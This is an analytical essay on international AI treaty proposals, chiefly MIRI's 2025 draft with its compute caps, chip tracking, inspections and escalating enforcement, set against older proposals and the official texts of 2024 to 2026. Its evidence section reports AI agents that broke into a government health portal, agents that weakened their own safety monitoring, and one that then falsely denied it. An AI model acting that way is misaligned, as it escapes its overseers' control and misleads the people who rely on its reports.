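Most of the proposed sanctions depended on governments being willing to punish their own companies or one another. Hughes wanted violations to trigger compulsory measures, from economic sanctions to military force. He also noted that the UN had been unable to compel Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate fully with inspectors, or Sudan to admit investigators of genocide. His more practical model was the international rules on patents and copyright, under which a state must stop its own firms from copying foreign goods or face sanctions. Those rules have some force because the injured country can see the copies on sale and has a commercial interest in retaliating, but other countries would not be able to see a secret AI project.

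Gubrud and Altmann noted that governments have generally kept the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although those agreements have no compliance measures. A state that cheated would gain only a slightly nastier weapon. Cheating on an agreement about general AI could gain a state far more. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), by Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, examined how general AI differed from nuclear weapons, and Shulman developed the comparison with Stuart Armstrong two years later. They argued that if AI could rapidly design better AI, a lead of a few months might put one country many technological generations ahead, enough to disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons.

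Punishing a government after it had secretly produced superintelligence might be useless, because it might have nothing to fear from a fine, a trade embargo or an army. By contrast, other countries could still deter the Soviet Union after it tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Enforcement would therefore have to stop a superintelligence project before it succeeded, based on the weak evidence inspectors could collect.

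Shulman and Armstrong also saw stronger reasons for governments to reach an agreement. An accident with superintelligent AI could kill its builders along with everyone else, so a state that cheated would endanger itself. Fear of such an accident would restrain a government that took the danger seriously. But they recognised that the countries most likely to take the lead in a race were those with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk, and this fear would restrain those countries least.

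One proposal was that early AI systems might make enforcement possible. If the first advanced systems caused no disaster but gave some countries a decisive advantage, those countries could use them to impose safety rules on everyone and slow later development. This might have worked technically, but it would not have been a treaty in the usual sense, since the leading countries would have set the rules and other states would have had little choice. It also required the leading countries to get through the most dangerous stage of the race before anyone could enforce the rules meant to make that stage safe.

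## How do the AI treaty drafts written since 2023 differ?

The early writers could not say what an inspector should look for in an AI laboratory. This was clearer by 2023, because building a leading AI model took thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies could make. Campaigners and researchers began to draft treaties focused on those chips. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a fixed amount of computing, and noted that few people had yet tried to write a concrete proposal.

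Two years later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of fifteen articles with a commentary. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had supplied much of Wilson's material on AI. The draft would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely result of building it with present methods. The draft argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so governments could support it without accepting that catastrophe is the most likely result.

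### Limits on training, chips and research

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and computing power in H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
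| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Permitted training with more than 10²² FLOP | Approval in advance, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The top limit was below what leading developers were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The draft would not recall these models, because developers had released many for anyone to download. People could keep using them but could not improve them much through further training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

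American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve medium-sized training runs. A French company, for example, would need written permission from both, and either could refuse.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Running efficiently, sixteen chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A serious violation would therefore usually require a larger cluster, which the owner would have to keep where inspectors could watch it. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

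Limits on computing would not be enough on their own, because researchers keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years of research, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²², a level at which the draft requires no approval. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

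The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general AI, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish work in the prohibited categories. Joy had urged a similar relinquishment of knowledge but did not draft a treaty.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. This would be hard to judge, since the transformer, for example, was originally a system for translating languages, and a reviewer could easily have classed it as a harmless application. The draft leaves such decisions to a research division of its technical body, so developers would know the computing limit in advance but not always which research was allowed.

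### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already examined which rules governments could check and how soon. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres to count chips and install cameras. Most of the more advanced methods would take years to develop. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it was by how quickly it replied to servers in known locations, but anyone who extracted its secret digital key could make another device reply in its place. A sealed processor that monitored a chip's work without revealing the chip owner's secrets might be ready for testing in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that the international proposals depended on technical mechanisms that governments could not yet rely on.

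One of the simpler methods relies on a difference between training a model and running it. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions need to send out very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. Customers could still use existing models, but the chips could not work together efficiently on a large training run.

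A data centre could also keep a record of everything its chips did. Inspectors would check it by rerunning a sample of the work, and the operator would show that any unaccounted-for time was too short to allow a violation. By the draft's figures, a centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in 1.2 days, so an operator could violate the treaty by hiding about 4 percent of a month's work.

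Scher and Thiergart expected two developments to make verification harder. Better algorithms would let a smaller cluster do the same damage, and advances in distributed training would let several distant data centres train a model together. Inspectors might then have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips, so Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret buildings.

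### Finding hidden projects

Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. (A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI.) A low limit does not make known chips much harder to monitor, but a small data centre is far harder to find than a large one. The table shows how long each size of site would need to break the 2025 draft's main limit, and what would be visible from outside. The description of the largest site comes from the draft, and the other three from Koopmanschap and Barten.

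| Size of site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer outside could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | A footprint and power use that are hard to hide |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Large cooling equipment, usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

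A site too small for satellites to identify could therefore exceed the limit in under two weeks. Sales records are more useful here than satellite photographs. The research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

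The 2025 draft would also rely heavily on people. Members would have to protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview AI researchers, check where they were working and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential. Tracking that many people is feasible, but it might not reveal a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a research ban, but does not specify which research a treaty should restrict.

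Challenge inspections are the draft's weakest provision. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter, because blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Barring the accused country from voting would fix this, although both powers might then refuse to join. Under the draft as written, they would have to monitor each other mainly through their own intelligence agencies.

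The timetable is inconsistent too. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. Under an appendix, they would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years for the smallest. A government that took the full two years would breach Article V after 120 days.

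### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft's response to a suspected violation would escalate in steps:

1. A member raises its concern with the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The Executive Council investigates. If it finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions.
3. Members impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
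4. As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by military force.

The last step could also be used against countries that had never joined. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Wilson's fines and Howard's referral to the Security Council would have done little to stop a country about to gain a decisive advantage. Force might stop it, and Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. But the legal basis they rely on is doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter gives a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act against an expected attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary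 sense. Treaty members could promise not to treat strikes on one another's AI projects as aggression, but they could not consent on behalf of a non-member, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version of the text, admits that its drafters "are not well-versed in international law".

Hidden sites are hard to identify, so a government might have to decide on an attack with poor evidence and could strike by mistake. If the target state had nuclear weapons, the attack could start a global catastrophe. The draft requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate, but the Executive Council would review it only after it had begun.

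Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign all this at once. They sketch a gradual start in which the United States and China first declare that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods before adopting the limits. This resembles a framework convention and has the same drawback, which is that none of the early stages has a deadline. Yet they argue that delay makes control harder because chips spread and models improve.

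### Other ways to design a treaty

The nonprofit group Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let development continue until it came too close to a loss of human control. Members, including at least the United States and China, would then halt any potentially unsafe training. National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, would decide when that point had come. Their decision is the closest modern equivalent of Wilson's expert finding. The treaty would be easier to sign than an immediate ban, since nobody would have to stop anything at first. But the institutes belong to governments, and a government whose companies were ahead would have a reason to find that the danger point had not yet been reached.

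The researcher Haydn Belfield focused on building institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes his plan, which combines national regulation based on computing power with an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A separate agreement on secure chips would follow the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and its allies would develop the most advanced AI together. Inspectors would find it easier to monitor one joint project than several competing companies. However, China would have to accept controls while its main rival went ahead, an inequality like the one non-nuclear states have long resented.

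In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) addressed when the limits should end, which most drafts had treated briefly. The 2025 draft has no expiry date and only suggests conditions for relaxing it, such as several years of success in research on controlling AI. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

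Finke recommends that governments restrict training for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. This reverses the order of the 1985 ozone convention, which suits a hazard that may give no warning. But if governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they would need another agreement to extend the limits for two more years. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to lapse.

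### Old and new compared

| | Howard, Version B | Abbott and colleagues | Wilson | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All nanotechnological engineering | Nanotechnology | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI | Advanced general AI, its chips and related research |
| Trigger | None; the ban applies at once | Later agreement on a protocol | Experts find reasonable grounds for concern | Training or chips above a fixed limit |
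| Verification | Declarations and challenge inspections | National reports | Registration and regular inspections | Chip tracking, monitoring, intelligence, informants, challenge inspections |
| Enforcement | Compensation, referral to the Security Council | Left for later | Fines, court orders, state liability | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Membership | Any state that consents | Any state, with separate consent to each protocol | All states, bound by majority or two-thirds votes | All states, led by the United States and China |

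The fixed limit is the biggest improvement on Wilson's trigger. A company can estimate beforehand how much computing it will use, and a government knows what it is agreeing to. The draft also avoids the question of purpose that weakens the Biological Weapons Convention. Unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

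Someone still has to choose the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses. In an emergency, the head of the technical body they propose could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to approve a longer change. A campaigners' open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, also asks for limits that fall as algorithms improve. Expert judgement would still be needed, but mostly to set a general rule rather than to judge each project, because a general rule is easier to apply and harder to bend for a favoured company.

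Inspectors can also count chips, and few companies make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Few weapons materials have had so narrow a supply chain. Inspectors would lose this advantage if better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on home computers. Chip-based treaties therefore need to start early, and they need some control over research to keep working.

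The supply chain also helps with the weakness Baum found in Wilson's proposal, that countries could gain by staying out. Under the 2025 draft, countries would generally have to join to buy or use AI chips. The Montreal Protocol applied similar pressure by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it. Taiwan probably could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

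Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing with each other, so smaller countries would lose most of the influence that Wilson's voting rules had offered them. This rule makes amendment quick and reflects who builds the most advanced AI, but many governments would find the treaty humiliating to sign. *Article II* of the companion version gives the power to authorise development to a body called the ISIA instead of the coalition's technical body.

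### Inherited or reinvented?

None of the 87 works in the 2025 draft's reference list is by Wilson, Howard or Abbott. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cite them either. The drafters may have known about the earlier proposals but do not appear to have built on them.

The similarities probably come from using the same earlier treaties as models. Howard borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty, and the 2025 draft cites both, along with nuclear agreements that early writers used less. The fear of an arms race comes more directly from earlier work. Wilson took it from the Singularity Institute, and the 2025 draft cites a later paper on the subject by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two of whom had compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2011.

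The new drafters started again without using earlier work that could have helped them. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Wilson had already examined a similar idea for changes to the human genome and found that the existing crime requires an attack on civilians. The drafters propose expanding the definition, and his article would have shown them what to change. Abbott's work on coordinating national regulators could also have helped with the early stages of their proposal, which lack an organisation to keep governments moving from one stage to the next.

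### Would the evidence of 2026 satisfy Wilson's test?

Wilson's experts needed data that gave reasonable grounds for concern, but in 2013 the case against AI consisted almost entirely of arguments. By late 2026 there were incidents to examine. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that one agent had broken into an Australian government portal for health insurance data in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

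Two other cases are closer to what Wilson feared. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Some evidence also supported Good's argument that AI could speed up its own improvement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

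This evidence would probably have met Wilson's test, at least for compulsory reporting, licences and outside monitoring. As with the bird flu experiments in ferrets, people observed a dangerous property before it caused a disaster. The evidence does not show that any existing system could cause a global catastrophe, and Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of the portal breach as minor. Whether it would justify a ban depends on how much risk is acceptable, which Wilson never specified.

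A regulator deciding whether to lift a ban would learn more from the kind of failure, such as an agent hiding what it had done, than from the number of incidents. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. Someone who wanted to keep the ban in place could cause incidents deliberately, and a year with few incidents among restricted models would be weak evidence about more powerful ones.

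The same evidence points to a gap in the 2025 draft, which mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could do this, a treaty would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. METR's estimate suggests that this point has arrived or is close. A treaty signed now would need detailed rules for running advanced models, especially inside the companies that build them.

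### The main objections

Critics worry that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, because it would centralise computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some surveillance, but it does little to protect a researcher whose government uses employment checks to punish dissent. Monitoring data centres is also much easier to defend than monitoring people, so the research ban creates most of the agreement's political difficulty, even though the limits on computing would gradually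 fail without it.

Others ask why a halt should last for decades when AI might soon do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that people might not be able to trust the results of either. AI is now speeding up research, so the doubt about ability looks weaker, but some agents have weakened their own monitoring, which makes the doubt about trust look stronger. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments could build AI agents to obey treaties, which might make otherwise unworkable agreements possible. If those agents had to be far more reliable than today's, they could not help much with a treaty meant to buy time to make AI reliable.

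A third group would rather build defences, as people do against most dangerous technologies. The draft replies that attackers sometimes have a lasting advantage, as they may with biological weapons, and that even a good defence can arrive too late. That supports restricting the most dangerous systems, but defences are no less worthwhile, since the treaty might fail.

Some people think the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that broke the agreement could start training at once, whereas if governments had dismantled the chip industry, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve the benefits of existing AI and were optimistic that inspection and the threat of force would be enough. That optimism is hard to share, at least for a limit as low as theirs, because sites with 1,000 chips or fewer are difficult to find.

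The most common objection, which Scher and colleagues raised themselves when they published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, is that governments will not agree. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, one participant argued that such drafts "won't go anywhere" and would not determine what a real treaty contained. The drafters reply that if leaders became alarmed, they would need a text ready to negotiate from. Interest among international lawyers has grown since then. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI after warnings from the heads of technology companies. Lawyers could fix the veto over inspections and the doubtful claim of self-defence fairly quickly, but the whole design would still depend on the consent of the two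 governments.

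## Have governments adopted anything like these proposals?

*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) examined which bodies could take up a single treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering. Most global treaties come out of the UN General Assembly, but only a member state or certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda, and Wilson and Baum had no government backing. They thought a proposal would probably have to work its way up through other UN bodies, each of which had drawbacks. At the time, they were raising money for further treaty research through an online campaign advertised on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website.

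| Route | Attraction in 2013 | Drawback in 2013 | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Usual source of global treaties | Closed to outsiders without a government's support | Set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025 |
| Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) | Consultative status for over 3,500 non-governmental organisations | Only states can propose treaty text | No treaty on these technologies |
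| World Health Organization (WHO) | Already worked on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Only one treaty, on tobacco; little money; AI outside its mandate | Adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 |
| UNESCO | A commission of 18 scholars on the ethics of technology | Usually produces soft law | Non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 |
| OECD | Scientific and economic expertise | Only 34 members | Non-binding AI principles, 2019 |
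| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Had launched the ozone and hazardous-waste treaties | Engineered viruses and AI seemed outside its mandate | Its assembly could not agree in 2019 even to study geoengineering |
| New international body | Could cover every technology and include outside experts | Governments would have to create it first | No body covers all four technologies |

Doubts about UNESCO and the OECD proved right, since both have produced recommendations on AI but no treaty. The WHO's pandemic agreement deals mainly with preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines, and does not create the licensing system for dangerous experiments that Wilson wanted.

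They called a new body "perhaps the best option" because no existing one covered all the possible catastrophes. It would begin by studying the benefits, risks and ethics of the technologies, and might later draft a treaty. This was a much gentler start than in Wilson's law article, where the experts could have banned things from the outset. The model for the new body was the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and environmental groups that drafted the endangered-species convention, CITES. The example is less encouraging than they made it sound. Governments concluded CITES in Washington in 1973, ten years after the union's members first called for it, and not at the 1972 Stockholm conference, as the proposal states.

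Wilson and Baum also warned of "treaty fatigue". Some poorer countries lacked the staff and money to administer more treaties, while some richer ones disliked international law or did not want to pay for new obligations. Wilson and Baum thought relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe might overcome this fatigue.

### Nanotechnology, geoengineering and autonomous weapons

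Governments had already held four years of informal talks on nanotechnology, which Rejeski found unproductive. Participants at the first meeting, in Alexandria, Virginia, called for shared data, a role for industry and civil society, and permanent arrangements to continue the dialogue. Later meetings in Brussels and Japan did not produce a binding code of conduct. The European Commission wrote its own voluntary code, but Rejeski thought the United States was unlikely to support it because it emphasised precaution.

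In 2013 the OECD's governing council recommended that members apply their existing chemical-safety rules to nanomaterials, with changes where necessary. The recommendation is not legally binding, and it rests on much the same assumption that Rejeski criticised in 2008, that existing rules would be enough. It covers ordinary nanomaterials, not the self-copying machines that Howard feared.

States went further on geoengineering. In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that, except for small, controlled research studies, no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks had been properly considered. The decision relies on the precautionary approach and leaves it to a project's proponents to justify it, much as ETC Group wanted for new technologies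 in general. The parties have reaffirmed the decision at later meetings. But it is not binding, no international body assesses projects under it, and the United States has never joined the convention.

The parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted a stronger rule in October 2013. Their amendment listed marine geoengineering techniques that governments could permit only after testing a project's scientific legitimacy, as the Geoengineering Politics Blog's *London Protocol Adopts Amendments to Regulate All Marine Geoengineering* (2013) reported. The first technique on the list was ocean fertilisation, which is meant to make plankton grow and might remove carbon dioxide from the air. A company had tried it in July 2012, dropping about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada. The parties can add other techniques to the list without negotiating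 a new treaty. Wilson wanted a broader power of this kind, covering whole technologies.

The amendment would bind the states that accept it, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it. The United Kingdom deposited its acceptance in June 2016 with the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Five years after the parties adopted the amendment, only three of the 51 had accepted it. It was still not in force in 2025, according to IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025), and the IMO reported that the parties had drawn up a work plan to increase ratifications. *Global Shipping Regulators Warn of Negative Impacts of Marine Geoengineering* says that a working group was still clarifying how the dumping treaties apply to these techniques. This amendment has already taken longer than the eight to ten years that ETC Group had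 expected for negotiating and ratifying its far broader convention on all new technologies.

Altmann wanted governments to ban dangerous weapons before armies deployed them. Governments had a chance to do this with autonomous weapons, which they began discussing in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. In 2019 the participants agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but the principles are not binding. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

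There is still no treaty. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged states on 24 November 2026 to start negotiating a binding one. He also told the Security Council that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. Governments may therefore be losing the head start that Altmann wanted them to use.

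### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it deals mainly with matters such as discrimination, privacy and a person's ability to challenge a decision. Governments must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to these values and consider whether to ban particular uses. They report to a conference of the parties, as Abbott and colleagues had recommended for nanotechnology.

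The Council of Europe's AI convention sets a stricter rule for public authorities than for companies. Each government "shall apply" the convention to its own authorities, but for companies it need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. SecurityWeek criticised this difference. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links it to the convention's negotiation in an organisation devoted largely to human rights. Governments can choose to apply the convention to companies too. Norway declared that it would apply the main principles and obligations to them, and the European Union said that it would do so through its own AI Act.

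Other exemptions matter more for catastrophic risk. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore largely not apply to a company that trained a very dangerous model but kept it in-house. Wilson's proposal and the 2025 agreement both include controls at that stage.

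By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The signatories included the United States but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

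### The appeals of autumn 2026

The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Frontier models are the most advanced ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with access for independent evaluators. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

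This is the official text that comes closest to Wilson's expert body, and it has the fixed warning points that Abbott's framework lacked. But when a model crossed a threshold, the institution would only convene governments. It would have no power to stop the developer, and the signatories have promised only to look into creating it.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration stayed open to others, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, although it omits one of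 the companies. Of the two governments' copies, only the Dutch one names verification among the matters on which results are urgent.

The signatories promise a common framework for testing advanced models, published results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Companies commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. This covers far more systems and applies much earlier than the failsafe Wilson had proposed, which was only for superintelligent AI that controlled weapons. But Wilson wanted experts to approve the mechanism, while under the Paris Call each company decides what counts as one, and outside evaluation of its models is required only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

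The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 meeting of the G20 group of large economies, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

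At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres made a more ambitious proposal to create a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries would share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, which would help a regulator learn before a disaster. He suggested that countries first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

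The General Assembly has created two bodies that could help put these proposals into practice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every government take part in the discussion. Together they look much like the first stage of the new body that Wilson and Baum preferred, though they cover only AI. Neither has a mandate to draft a treaty. The Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot oblige governments to negotiate one, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it.

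### Why is there still no binding treaty?

Governments have generally adopted the cheaper parts of the early designs and left out the parts that would restrain them.

| Official text or process | Legal force | Closest early design | Main element missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology dialogue, 2004–2008 | None | Framework convention of Abbott and colleagues | A treaty and permanent institutions |
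| Biodiversity decision on geoengineering, 2010 | Recommendation | ETC Group's approval before release | A body to assess projects |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Binding, but not in force in 2025 | ETC Group's assessments, with Wilson's power to add to the list | Enough ratifications |
| Autonomous-weapons talks, from 2014 | Non-binding principles | Altmann's preventive arms control | A ban and any verification |
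| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding, but not in force by October 2026 | Framework convention of Abbott and colleagues | Control of military AI and most research |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Wilson's expert body | Power to stop a developer |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Wilson's failsafe, as a voluntary promise | Outside approval and common limits |
| Guterres's proposal, November 2026 | None | Wilson and Baum's new body | Governments' agreement to negotiate |

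The lack of visible harm may explain why governments held back on nanotechnology, since the series of accidents that Rejeski thought might force them to act did not happen. It explains less about AI. The September call refers to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those incidents helped to persuade some twenty leaders to ask for an international institution, but they did not produce a binding commitment. States also do not always wait for visible harm before they act. They banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and they adopted both geoengineering rules without a demonstrated catastrophe.

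Weak institutions explain some of the delay, most clearly in Geneva, where the consensus rule lets any state that wants to keep autonomous weapons block a treaty. But governments can leave a blocked forum, as they did with landmines, and the 152 that voted for the 2023 resolution could negotiate their own treaty. Supporters of a treaty have probably stayed in Geneva because they want the military powers to join.

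Treaty fatigue better explains what happened with the London Protocol. The parties had already agreed on the text, and few governments had a marine geoengineering industry to protect. They did not get around to accepting it, or did not think it worth the trouble. Something similar may be happening with the Council of Europe's convention. Andorra, which is not competing to build advanced AI, signed it on the first day but had not ratified it two years later.

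The flaws in the early proposals are probably the least important reason that governments have not adopted them. Governments had good reasons to refuse both Wilson's treaty and Howard's Version B, but there is no sign that they examined either text closely enough to reject it for those reasons. They have not adopted the more modest ideas either, such as binding international standards for laboratories that make viruses more contagious.

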